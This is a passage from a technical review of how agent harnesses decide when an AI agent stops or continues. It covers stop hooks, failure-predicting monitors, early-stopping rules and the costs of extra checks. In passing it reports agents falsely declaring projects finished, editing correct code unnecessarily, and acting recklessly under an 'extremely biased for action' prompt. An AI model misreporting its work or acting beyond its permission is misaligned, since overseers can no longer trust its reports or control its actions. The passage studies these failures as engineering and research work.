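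OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) acknowledges that GPT-5.1 may stop long tasks before reaching a complete solution, and calls this behaviour "promptable". Its suggested instruction tells the model to carry changes through to testing and to be "extremely biased for action", so if the user asks whether to do something and the model thinks the answer is yes, the model should do it. The guide does not report a measured effect for this instruction.

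That last instruction is risky, because a user who asks whether to delete some files may only want an opinion. In Liu and Han's experiment, a similar instruction to act immediately made GPT-5.4 more reckless.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives more balanced advice. It warns that old prompts often over-specify the process, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track, and it recommends explicit stopping conditions. For example, after each tool result, the model should check whether it can now answer the main request with useful evidence, and answer if it can. It should search again if a required fact is missing, but not just to improve the wording or add examples. This guide also gives no figures for the effect on early stops.

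The newest guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, returns to persistence while specifying when the model may stop. It notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The suggested prompt tells the model to take any next step it has permission for, and to stop for the user only in these cases:

- The scope of the task has changed significantly.
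- Something concrete is blocking the work.
- The user has to make a decision.
- The next action is destructive or can't be reversed.

These exceptions cover most of the legitimate stops described earlier, including the order for shares in an unnamed company. The guide also suggests a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply, which would suit requests that mix possible and impossible work. OpenAI again reports no measured effect. The only figure in these four guides for a reminder to persist comes from a much older model, and it is for the combined effect of that reminder and two others.

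### Blocking the stop

A harness can keep the loop running even if the agent doesn't follow an instruction to continue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports this through hooks, which are checks or commands that the harness runs at fixed points. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the `Stop` event occurs when the model finishes responding. A hook attached to that event can block the stop and give the model a reason to continue.

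The check can be an ordinary script. A developer could write one that works like this:

```
when the agent tries to stop:
    if a stop hook has already sent it back:
        allow the stop
    run the project's tests
    if any test fails:
        block the stop and report the failures
    otherwise:
        allow the stop
```

The first condition prevents an endless loop. Claude Code provides a flag for this, `stop_hook_active`. An example script on claudefa.st, an independent site about the software, uses the flag this way and blocks the stop while a file marks the task as incomplete. But a hook that always allows the second attempt to stop can send the agent back only once, so the agent then stops even if the tests still fail. A counter would let the hook send the agent back more times while still limiting the run.

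A hook can also fail without anyone noticing. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a script can block an action by ending with exit code 2, a number that reports its result to the harness. With most other error codes, the action usually goes ahead. Many testing programs report failed tests with code 1, so if a developer used one directly as a stop hook, failing tests might not block anything. ECT instead sends the agent back if the check itself fails to run properly.

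For requirements that a script can't test, Claude Code can use a model to check whether the agent has completed all the requested tasks. If the check fails, the model's reason becomes the agent's next instruction. If the model marks the condition as impossible to satisfy, the harness lets the agent stop, which avoids pushing it to continue or to falsely report success. An experimental version gives the checking model tools, so that it can inspect files and run commands instead of relying on what the hook passes to it.

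Anthropic gives no figures for how many early stops these hooks prevent or how often they delay finished work. A hook that runs tests should be reliable when the tests cover the whole request, but it will accept unfinished work that the tests don't cover. A hook that prompts a model has the same basic design as Liu's full-record critic and could make the same two kinds of mistake.

Projects that last for many sessions need a record of the remaining work, because each new session starts without the earlier conversation. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, an outside summary of Anthropic's guidance, describes later sessions in which the agent sees existing progress and wrongly declares the whole project finished. In one of its harnesses, Anthropic had one agent break the product description into a list of tasks and another implement them one feature at a time. A stop hook could read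 such a list and block the agent from stopping while any task remained open. However, if the agent itself marks the tasks as done, the hook checks only the agent's claims.

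## Rules that end failing runs early

A check that keeps sending an agent back can keep it working on a task it will never finish. To limit this waste, developers also build checks that end a run early when it seems likely to fail. The rule that forced an answer after five useless search results is one example. Such a rule can cause a false abort, ending a run that would have succeeded. A false abort is also a premature termination, but the harness causes it instead of the model.

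### Loops with no limit

The crudest rule of this kind is a fixed limit on steps, time or spending, and some published agents lack even that. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat model or tool calls indefinitely. Their program, which analyses code without running it, flagged 74 loops. They read the code and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects (about 0.7% of the total). The program may have missed others, and the study doesn't measure how often these loops fail to stop in practice.

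None of the 68 loops had a firm limit. Many could end only if the model or a tool produced the right output. One of them, in an assistant published by NVIDIA, works much like a gate. If the model returns neither a tool call nor usable text, the code adds "Respond with a real output." to the history and queries the model again. The code doesn't limit the number of attempts, so the loop would continue for as long as the model returned empty replies, with a longer history each time.

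Most agent frameworks offer a step limit, but developers can leave it out, disable it or put it in the wrong place. For example, a step limit on a nested agent does not stop an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent.

A fixed limit will end any loop it covers, regardless of how the run is going. A hopeless run continues until it reaches the limit, and the limit may stop a slow run just before it would have succeeded. A rule that predicts failure could end the hopeless run sooner and allow a higher limit for the slow one.

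### Predicting failure from hidden states

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, based such a rule on the model's internal activations. They tested three small models on TextCraft, a text game in which the agent crafts items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The rule is a cascade of six gates, one after each of the first six steps:

```
after step r, for r = 1 to 6:
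    score = probe_r(hidden state at the end of the agent's action)
    if score > threshold_r:
        abort the run
```

Each gate has its own threshold and linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden-state activations and converts it to a probability of failure. The researchers trained the probes on finished runs with known outcomes.

After a single step, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.86 on TextCraft. A monitor that used only visible signs, such as error messages and output length, was barely better than chance at that point. It became informative around the third or fourth step, when over a third of the runs had already finished.

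The main difficulty is that a successful run has to pass every gate. Suppose that 100 runs would succeed and that each gate, on its own, would wrongly abort 2% of them. The number that survive all six gates depends on how much the gates' mistakes overlap:

```
all gates reject the same 2 runs:   100 - 2       = 98 survive
gates err independently:            100 × 0.98^6  ≈ 89 survive
each gate rejects 2 other runs:     100 - (6 × 2) = 88 survive
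```

A developer who wants to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded (a recall of 90%) can't set every gate to 98%, because the six gates combined can end at most 10 of every 100 such runs.

Dividing the allowed loss of successful runs equally among the gates is wasteful, because the probes become accurate at different times. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the AUROC was only 0.59 after the first step but 0.90 after the third. For the same loss of successful runs, a gate at the first step would probably catch far fewer failing runs than a gate at the third. However, aborting later saves less computation.

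Ruan and colleagues chose the division by testing all 46,656 combinations of recall levels on held-out runs. Each gate could have one of six levels, from 85% to 100%, where 100% switches the gate off. They kept the combination that saved the most tokens while overall recall stayed at least two points above the target.

| Test and model | Equal split, 90% recall | Best single gate, 90% recall | Searched cascade, 90% recall | Searched cascade, 95% recall |
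|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.4% | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 5.9% | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

The figures are shares of all generated tokens saved. The searched cascade did best in every row, and the equal split saved almost nothing. One likely reason for the equal split's failure is a shortage of data. To set a threshold, the researchers require a cautious estimate of the gate's recall, a 95% lower confidence bound, to reach the chosen level. Even for a gate that aborts no successful run, this bound depends on the number of successes, n, in the data:

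```
highest recall the data can support = 0.05^(1/n)

n =  59:  about 95%
n = 149:  about 98%
n = 299:  about 99%
```

The thresholds in each row are based on about 160 runs, including failures, so a gate at 98% could not have aborted any run unless the success rate was at least 93%. The search avoids this problem by switching some gates off and allowing larger losses at the others.

Average recall was always within 2.4 points of its target, but individual trials varied more. For Qwen2.5-7B on TextCraft, recall fell short of 90% in 4 of 20 random splits. A developer who needs a guarantee can test the finished cascade once on new runs, but certifying 99% recall would take at least 299 successful runs, and the guarantee no longer holds if the tasks change.

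Even when the cascade meets a recall target of 90%, an agent that would have completed 70 of 100 tasks completes only 63. The saved tokens could be used for retries, but Ruan and colleagues did not test this. They measured savings only in tokens, not in time or money. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so an outside developer usually can't apply it to a proprietary model.

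### Asking the model whether it can finish

A simpler approach is to ask the agent whether it can finish. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, on tasks with a limited budget of tokens or other resources. At each step, the model estimated how much more it would need to finish, or answered "impossible". The stopping rule ends the run at the first "impossible".

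Depending on the model, this rule saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens and also gave the highest rate of false alarms. The results varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs, by model | False "impossible" answers, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (questions that need several searches) | 0 to 19.4% | 2 of 1,677 |
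| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 10.8 to 48.0% | 15 of 2,843 |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 7.0 to 50.7% | 0 of 2,560 |
| Warehouse (a simulated supply chain) | 41.9 to 90.9% | 545 of 6,399 |

Warehouse, the most artificial of the four, had the largest savings and 97% of the false alarms. Lin and colleagues took finished runs and assigned each one a cash target and resource limits, chosen so that exactly half the runs would fall short. The overall savings therefore depend partly on how many impossible cases they included. On software repair, which is closer to ordinary agent work, the rule raised no false alarms in the sample but stopped only 44 of 125 failed runs.

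The false-alarm counts understate the risk to a successful run. They are per prediction, and each run gets a new prediction at every step, so the risk accumulates as in a cascade. The totals also seem to include predictions on failed runs. For GPT-5.2 on Warehouse, the reported false-alarm rate is 13.8% (176 of 1,279). If half of the 1,279 predictions came from runs that could succeed, the rate among that half was about 28%.

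Lin and colleagues measured all this by replay. They let every run finish, then showed the model each partial record and asked for an estimate. In live use, the extra questions would consume tokens and might change how the agent behaves.

The models predict failure late, which limits how much such a rule can save. On failed runs, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. A prediction of "impossible" also means only that the agent can't finish within its budget, so some of the aborted runs might have succeeded with a larger one.

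### A separate monitor for coding agents

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to monitor a coding agent without changing the agent. The monitor runs after steps 5, 8, 11 and so on. It reads the step number and the agent's three latest actions with their results, and returns a probability that the run will fail. It needs only the text of the run, so it also works with proprietary models.

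The training data came from about 4,900 finished programming tasks. Liang and colleagues labelled every excerpt from a failed run "abort" and every excerpt from a successful run as one of two alternatives, "continue" or "deliver". They then set the threshold in a way that allows for repeated checks:

```
peak(run) = highest failure score at any check in the run
threshold = value that at most 5% of successful runs' peaks reach
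```

Using the peak makes the 5% apply to whole runs, because a single high score is enough to end one. The main version averages the scores of five monitors, each with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers tested it on two sets of software repair tasks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro:

| Tasks and agent | Successes aborted | Failures aborted | Change in cost per solved task |
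|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

In the third row, the threshold transferred badly to new tasks. The false-abort rate was 27.8% instead of the intended 5%, and more than half of the aborted runs would have succeeded. The agent's success rate fell from 68% to 49%. Cost per solved task still fell because early aborts saved so much money, but a user who needs the other 40 tasks done would have to pay to run them again.

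Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs contributed, since they face more checks. The median successful run by GPT-5.6 Luna had 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, which means four checks on Pro and three on Verified. One more check can hardly explain a rise from 1% to 28%, so the monitor probably also gave higher failure scores to successful runs on Pro, a possibility the researchers mention too.

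One false abort occurred in a GPT-5.6 Luna run on a task from the scikit-learn software library. The agent had repeatedly tried to recover a malfunctioning terminal, and at step 20 the monitor gave a failure score of 0.955, above the threshold of 0.876. When the run was allowed to continue, the agent fixed the fault. Repeated recovery attempts can look like a hopeless loop when the monitor reads only the last three steps.

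The monitor's main advantage is its low price. Running all 425 Verified tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna cost $28.44, and the monitor added $0.44. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger general-purpose model, did the monitoring instead, its checks cost $33.20, more than the runs themselves.

Aborting a good run by mistake does less damage if the harness tries again. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), another study of coding agents, restarts aborted runs and gives the new attempt the record of the old one. It uses a limit of 5% false alarms when the only aim is to save money, but allows up to 25% when a restart will follow. The looser limit lets the monitor catch more failing runs.

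Monitors trained on final outcomes also learn from labels that don't distinguish failed runs in which the agent is stuck from those in which it is about to stop too early. In one of the failures that StopLoss missed, the agent's own tests passed and it was ready to finish, but the completed fix then failed the official tests. Aborting at that point would have saved almost nothing, while sending the agent back to look for missing work might have helped. A prediction of failure can therefore be a reason to continue as well as to abort.

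### Stopping when the answer stops changing

Other rules end a run when more work no longer seems to change the answer, and return the current answer instead of abandoning the task. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested one such rule on a loop in which one model writes an answer, a second criticises it and the first revises it. The models have the source documents from the start and call no tools.

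The rule converts each draft into a vector that represents its meaning, and measures how far the vector has moved since the previous draft:

```
distance = 1 - cosine similarity(current draft, previous draft)
stop if distance < 0.06 for two rounds in a row
```

On 60 questions from HotpotQA, the stopping rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds. The average quality score, which a language model assigned on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.004 lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Returning the first draft used 86% fewer tokens than six rounds and scored 0.030 higher, though this could also be chance. Stopping early did little harm in this test mainly because revision did not improve the answers much. Choosing the best draft for each question would have raised the score by 0.115, but the distance between drafts did not help identify that draft.

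*TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two stopping rules in a system that uses tools. Fifteen agents, with different combinations of code and web search, answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. One rule stopped the process when the majority answer stayed the same for two rounds. The other had a language model decide whether to stop, after a minimum of two rounds. The second rule did better, nearly matching the best accuracy of unlimited revision with 49% of the model calls. When the minimum was only one round, the model tended to stop too soon and accuracy fell.

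After the second round, the answers in this system became more uniform, but not always more accurate. On 2,500 very hard exam questions, the agents were increasingly all correct or all wrong, and some gave up correct answers. Agreement between agents that have read each other's work is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent agents.

A single agent can settle on a wrong answer for a simpler reason, which is that it repeats its own mistake. In the clips example, an agent that misreads the question as asking about May alone will answer 24. If it checks its work with the same misreading, it will answer 24 again. The distance between the two answers is zero, so a stability rule would accept the wrong answer. Repeating a calculation can reveal an arithmetic slip, but not a step that the agent leaves out each time.

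*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of early stopping in reasoning without tools. A program repeatedly asked a model for its current answer while the model worked through a problem. Stopping at the first three confident answers that agreed gave 50.5% accuracy, compared with 90.7% when the model finished its reasoning. Of 1,500 attempts, 731 stopped on a wrong answer.

Agreement at the end of the reasoning was much more reliable. When the last five answers all matched, they were right 90.4% of the time. A stopping rule can't use this because it must trigger when agreement first appears, before it's clear whether the answer will change later.

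Stability rules remain attractive because many correct answers settle early. *Settle* (2026) reports that, in a sample of mathematics problems, 87.8% of Qwen3-4B's attempts reached a correct answer early and kept it, typically about a fifth of the way through. However, identifying those points required the answer key. *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026), which concerns reading long documents, acknowledges that stability can't separate a settled right answer from a settled wrong one, and its rule also requires high confidence. Requiring confidence may not be enough, since the three matching answers in the 50.5% result also had to be confident.

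## When an extra check helps and when it does harm

A gate that prolongs runs can turn right answers into wrong ones, just as an early-stopping rule can abort a good run. Whether the gate helps overall depends on how often the answers it sends back are wrong, how often further work fixes wrong answers or breaks right ones, and how much time and compute that work takes.

### The break-even point

Suppose an agent has proposed an answer and the harness must decide whether to send it back. Four quantities matter:

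- p is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- r is the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that further work corrects.
- b is the break rate, the share of right answers that further work spoils.
- c is the cost of continuing, as a fraction of the value of a right answer.

If the answer is wrong, continuing corrects it with probability r. If it is right, continuing spoils it with probability b. The harness pays the cost either way, so continuing pays when:

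```
p·r - (1 - p)·b - c > 0
p·r + p·b           > b + c
p                   > (b + c) / (r + b)
```

With a repair rate of 40%, a break rate of 5% and a cost of 1%, the harness should continue if the answer has more than a 13% chance of being wrong. If the repair rate is only 5%, the threshold rises to 60%. If the repair rate is no higher than the cost, continuing is never worthwhile, even when the answer is certainly wrong.

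*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition without the cost term. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) writes it in terms of starting accuracy, which shows how quickly the requirement tightens as accuracy rises. If a harness sends back every answer, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the break rate for an agent that is right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95% accuracy, a break rate above about 5.3% causes a net loss even if the extra work corrects every wrong answer.

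If G-STEP's estimate were the chance that the answer is wrong, and extra steps took no time or compute, its 5% threshold would be right only if the repair rate were 19 times the break rate.

The formula gives equal weight to spoiling a right answer and repairing a wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* includes a weight for cases where spoiling is worse, such as when an agent changes a correct bank transfer. If spoiling counts five times as much as repairing, b becomes 5b in the formula. With a 40% repair rate, a 5% break rate and a cost term of zero, the threshold rises from 11% to 38%.

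### One gate on two tasks

The same gate can help on one task and do harm on another. Suppose a gate sends back 80% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones for further work, and that work makes 5% of the returned right answers wrong. The table shows this gate's effect on two invented sets of 1,000 tasks.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 50% | 83% |
| Repair rate | 40% | 5% |
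| Wrong answers sent back | 400 of 500 | 136 of 170 |
| Right answers sent back | 150 of 500 | 249 of 830 |
| Answers repaired | 160 | 6.8 |
| Answers spoiled | 7.5 | 12.45 |
| Net change | about +152 | about −6 |

The gate distinguishes right answers from wrong ones equally well on both tasks. On task A, 73% of the answers it sends back are wrong, far above the break-even point of 11% (ignoring cost). On task B, 35% are wrong, below the break-even point of 50%.

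The loss on task B came from high starting accuracy combined with a low repair rate. With a repair rate of 40%, the gate would have gained about 42 answers on task B despite the high starting accuracy. On task A, where starting accuracy was lower, it would have gained about 12 answers even with a repair rate of 5%.

A harness that sent every answer back once would gain 175 right answers on task A, 22.5 more than the gate, and lose 33 on task B. On task A, the gate's only advantage is that it avoids 450 continuations, so it is the better choice there only if avoiding one continuation is worth more than 5% of a right answer.

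The repair and break rates are invented, but the starting accuracies are close to those in two of G-STEP's tests. Qwen3-4B on arithmetic showed a large gain, and Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA showed a loss of one answer.

### Measured repair and break rates

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* reports measured rates for a simpler check, in which a model revises its answer once without tools or new evidence. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations tested, which covered 29 models and three tasks.

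Two of the combinations had nearly the same repair rate but opposite results:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Break rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Error rate needed to break even | 35% | 13% |
| Actual error rate | 83% | 11% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

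The smaller model changed correct answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger model's rate, but it still gained far more overall because it started with so few correct answers.

A gate trained on features of the first answer sometimes did better than revising every answer. On the same reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised all of them and 86.0% with the gate. In other cases the gate blocked useful revisions. On questions about cause and effect, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B improved from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% with the gate. These gate results are exploratory, because the surviving records don't show whether every gate was tested on data it wasn't trained on.

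The wording of the request to revise also affects accuracy. Eleven models revised the same first answers under five different instructions, and accuracy fell on average with all five. It fell least with a neutral request. As requests to switch answers became more forceful, the number of correct answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

Checks that use tools can repair more wrong answers and spoil fewer right ones. *AMTFV* (2026), a system that verifies mathematical answers through tool calls, repaired 18.4% of wrong answers and spoiled 2.8% of right ones. By the formula, it breaks even when 13% of the initial answers are wrong. The older method ProgCo repaired 9.4% and spoiled 3.7%, so it breaks even at 28%.

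The repair rate may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 corrected a larger share of its own errors than DeepSeek, a stronger model, did. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's, and a slip is easier to find on a second look than a misunderstanding of the problem. A stronger model would then make fewer errors and repair a smaller share of them.

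Adding material to a revision prompt can make a model break more working programs. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and the revisions broke 28. When the prompt also included help written by another model, Mistral, the revisions broke 100. A gate that adds a critique or a suggested plan could do similar damage if the added material is poor.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

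Predicting failure accurately does not guarantee that intervening will help. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic that watches an agent and predicts whether its run will fail. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure was high enough, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

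On HotpotQA, none of the four versions tested raised any model's success rate. Even the best version lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 64.0% to 38.5%. On GAIA, a set of harder tasks for general assistants, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 46.7% to at most 16.7%. Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7 had much smaller losses, or none.

The critic acted during the run rather than only at the stopping point, but the harm closely resembled false continuation. Nearly all of it came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Undoing a single action could make the agent drop a correct answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions.

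Better predictions would have had a limited benefit. For Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA, success was 57% with no intervention, 51% with the critic and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. Intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail, which requires knowing the outcome in advance, would have raised success to 64.7%. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would have raised it to 68%. When interruptions make an agent perform worse, a second independent attempt may therefore be safer, provided that the harness can identify the better one.

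The critic did slightly better on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agents usually fail. In a 50-task pilot with Qwen-3-8B, it repaired about 12% of failing runs and broke about 56% of successful ones. At those rates, intervention raises the overall success rate only if more than 82% of runs fail without it, and about 89% of them failed. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised success by 2.8 percentage points, consistent with the pilot.

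A developer could run such a pilot before switching on any gate, but the estimates would be rough. At a success rate of 11%, one pass through 50 tasks yields only five or six successful runs for estimating the break rate. Vasudev and colleagues also warn that rates measured on question answering probably won't hold for programming.

### Checking more than once

A gate that can fire repeatedly multiplies both effects. If the harness always continues, and the repair and break rates stay the same in every round, *MarkovScale* (2026) gives the accuracy after n rounds. In the notation used here:

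```
limit       = r / (r + b)
accuracy(n) = limit + (1 - r - b)^n × (starting accuracy - limit)
```

The limit is the accuracy at which a check fixes as many answers as it breaks. On task A the limit is 89%, so accuracy would rise from 50% to 67.5% after one round of checking and to 82% after three. On task B the limit is 50%, so three rounds would lower accuracy from 83% to 74%.

The rates probably change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that, over successive rounds, models asked to check their own answers became worse at recognising the right ones still in the loop. The answers that are easy to fix will also tend to be fixed first. Both are reasons to limit a gate to one or two continuations.

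### Retrying whenever a model stops

*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on sending a stopped model back to work. It sorts a model's responses on BFCL into four classes: calling a tool, asking the user for information, refusing, and seeking confirmation. The correct action is to call a tool in `base` and `long_context`, ask for information in `miss_param`, and refuse in `miss_func`.

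The paper's main measure is gold action recall, the share of conversations in which the model takes the right class of action at least once. Comparing it with accuracy helps show where a model fails. On `base`, ToolACE-2-8B had a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 50%, so its failures came from how it used tools rather than from a failure to call them at all. The measure is lenient, though, because a model that makes one of five required calls and then stops still counts as having taken the right action.

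Zhao and colleagues' retry applies whenever a response contains no readable tool call. The harness then:

1. removes that response from the history
2. adds the user's recent requests and a record of what the tools have done so far
3. tells the model to make exactly one tool call if any part of the request is missing from the record, and otherwise to answer normally.

The harness does this at most once per turn. It does not use a classifier to choose which stops to retry, so it is close to the always-continue control that G-STEP's evaluation lacks.

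The table shows how the retry changed accuracy on `base`. The last two columns are for a second retry, which discourages tool calls.

| Model | `base` accuracy, no retry | Change with retry after a stop | `miss_func`: change with retry after a suspect call | `miss_param`: change with retry after a suspect call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.5% | +11.5 | −11.5 | −8.5 |
| xLAM-2-8b | 79.0% | +3.0 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
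| Hammer-2.1-7B | 24.5% | +1.5 | −24.0 | −12.5 |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 50.0% | −21.0 | −15.5 | −5.0 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 48.0% | near zero | −8.5 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.0% | −0.5 | −11.0 | −30.0 |

Qwen3-8B and ToolACE-2-8B started with almost the same accuracy on the same 200 conversations, so the opposite results must come from their different repair and break rates. ToolACE-2-8B went from 100 passes to 58, which means the retry broke at least 42 of the 100 conversations the model had passed. Qwen3-8B gained 23 passes, so the retry repaired at least 23 of its 103 failures.

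ToolACE-2-8B lost accuracy because the retry led to an extra tool call that corrupted a state the original run had left correct. Suppose a user asks for 100 shares, and the agent buys them and reports the purchase. The retry deletes the report and prompts the agent to check whether anything is missing. If the agent then places the order again, the account holds 200 shares and the conversation fails. The instructions allowed the model to answer normally when the work was done, but that doesn't help a model that doesn't recognise finished work. An extra check is less risky in arithmetic, since repeating a correct calculation changes nothing outside the conversation.

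The harness retried at the end of every GPT-5.4 turn, but this barely changed the model's results and did not improve its accuracy, so the extra steps were wasted.

Most of Qwen3-8B's gain from the retry seems to have come from removing its earlier response. Across all four categories, the full retry raised its accuracy by 7.0 points, but a version that left the response in the history lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Most gates leave the rejected answer in the history, and the model may repeat it.

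The same retry can help a model on some tasks and hurt it on others. When Zhao and colleagues adapted it for the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, xLAM-2-8b's success rate on 114 retail tasks fell from 29.8% to 20.2%, although the retry had improved its score on BFCL's `base` category. Qwen3-8B solved three more retail tasks and one fewer of the 50 airline tasks, changes too small to distinguish from chance.

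An extra check can also discourage a model from asking a necessary question. In Zhao and colleagues' breakdown by category, Qwen3-8B had 17 more passes on `miss_func` with the retry but six fewer on `miss_param`, where the right action is to ask. The share of `miss_param` conversations in which the model asked fell by seven points. BFCL's scorer skips the turn where the model should ask, so the harm may be greater than the lost passes suggest.

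### Retrying after a suspect call

The second retry is for the opposite error, calling a tool when the model should ask or refuse. It triggers on the first call in a conversation that uses an unavailable function or a value the model was never given. The harness withdraws that call and tells the model not to call a tool on that turn.

This made models refuse more often. On `miss_func`, recall rose by 36 points for ToolACE-2-8B and 23.5 for GPT-5.4. But accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and category, by as much as 30 points.

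Poor timing seems to explain most of the damage. For the five open-weight models, only 11 to 49% of the retries, depending on the model and category, came on the turn where the model should not have called a tool. The rest blocked a tool call on a turn that required one. Of the 302 conversations that passed without the retry and failed with it, 262 included one of these mistimed retries.

The second version used the same detector as the first, but it also used the benchmark's marker for the turn on which the model should not call a tool. It acted only on that turn, replacing the suspect call with a fixed refusal. This raised accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations, by up to 13 points, and lowered it in none.

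That marker does not exist in ordinary use. The first retry has a similar limitation, because a developer must know in advance that the task calls for action to choose it over the second. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat both as diagnostic tests rather than products. Applying the first retry to every stop requires no labels, but it lowered accuracy on BFCL's four categories combined by 2.9 points for both xLAM-2-8b and gpt-oss-20b.

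### When the right action is to change nothing

Programming agents often edit code that is already correct. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested agents on 200 real bug reports for faults that had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the program alone, though agents could add tests or documentation. Agents made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model and harness.

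The instructions had a large effect. These are the shares of cases in which each model correctly left the program unchanged:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

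Checking whether the bug still existed helped the agents only when they also had explicit permission to do nothing. A continuation prompt that requires a corrected answer, like some of G-STEP's reflection prompts, does not include that permission.

The last instruction in the table, which permits the agent to do nothing, prevented unnecessary work on finished code but also led the agents to abandon unfinished code more often. Gloaguen and colleagues tested 150 cases in which an earlier patch had failed to fix the fault properly. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the program unchanged in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the instruction, these shares rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

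A continuation message can also resemble a user's complaint. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that standard coding agents edited their source files after more than half of mistaken complaints, sometimes breaking working code. In tests with one model, agents given rules to stand firm made the opposite mistake, leaving the code unchanged after 54 to 70% of valid bug reports.

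In the paper's own method, the agent writes a list of claims about which requirements it has met before it reads the complaint. It can then defend the finished parts and revise the others. In the same tests, the agent attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports when using this method. A gate could do the same by recording what the tools have already established before it prompts the agent to look again.

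The wording of a gate can also reduce the pressure on the agent to change something. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes several completion gates that send the agent one message when a turn contains no tool call, then let it stop the next time it tries. One tells the agent to reread its changes and fix anything wrong, "otherwise you may finish". The automated version of this gate states that the message does not come from the user, so the agent has less reason to read it as a complaint. Another gate tells the agent to run what it changed, and to report the work as unverified if it can't.

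### Gates on unfamiliar tasks

*ToolGate* gives the fullest test of whether a trained gate works on tasks it was not trained for, although its gate filters tool calls instead of checking decisions to stop. Its agents answer questions about images with tools that read text, find objects or crop the picture. Before each proposed call, a small classifier uses the record of the run to decide whether to allow the call or skip it.

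The researchers asked the agent for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. Of these calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one. These figures are p·r and (1 − p)·b in the break-even formula. Their difference is 1.9 points, so on average a call was worth making only if it cost less than 1.9% of a right answer's value. Some calls may have helped only later in the run, which this measure would miss.

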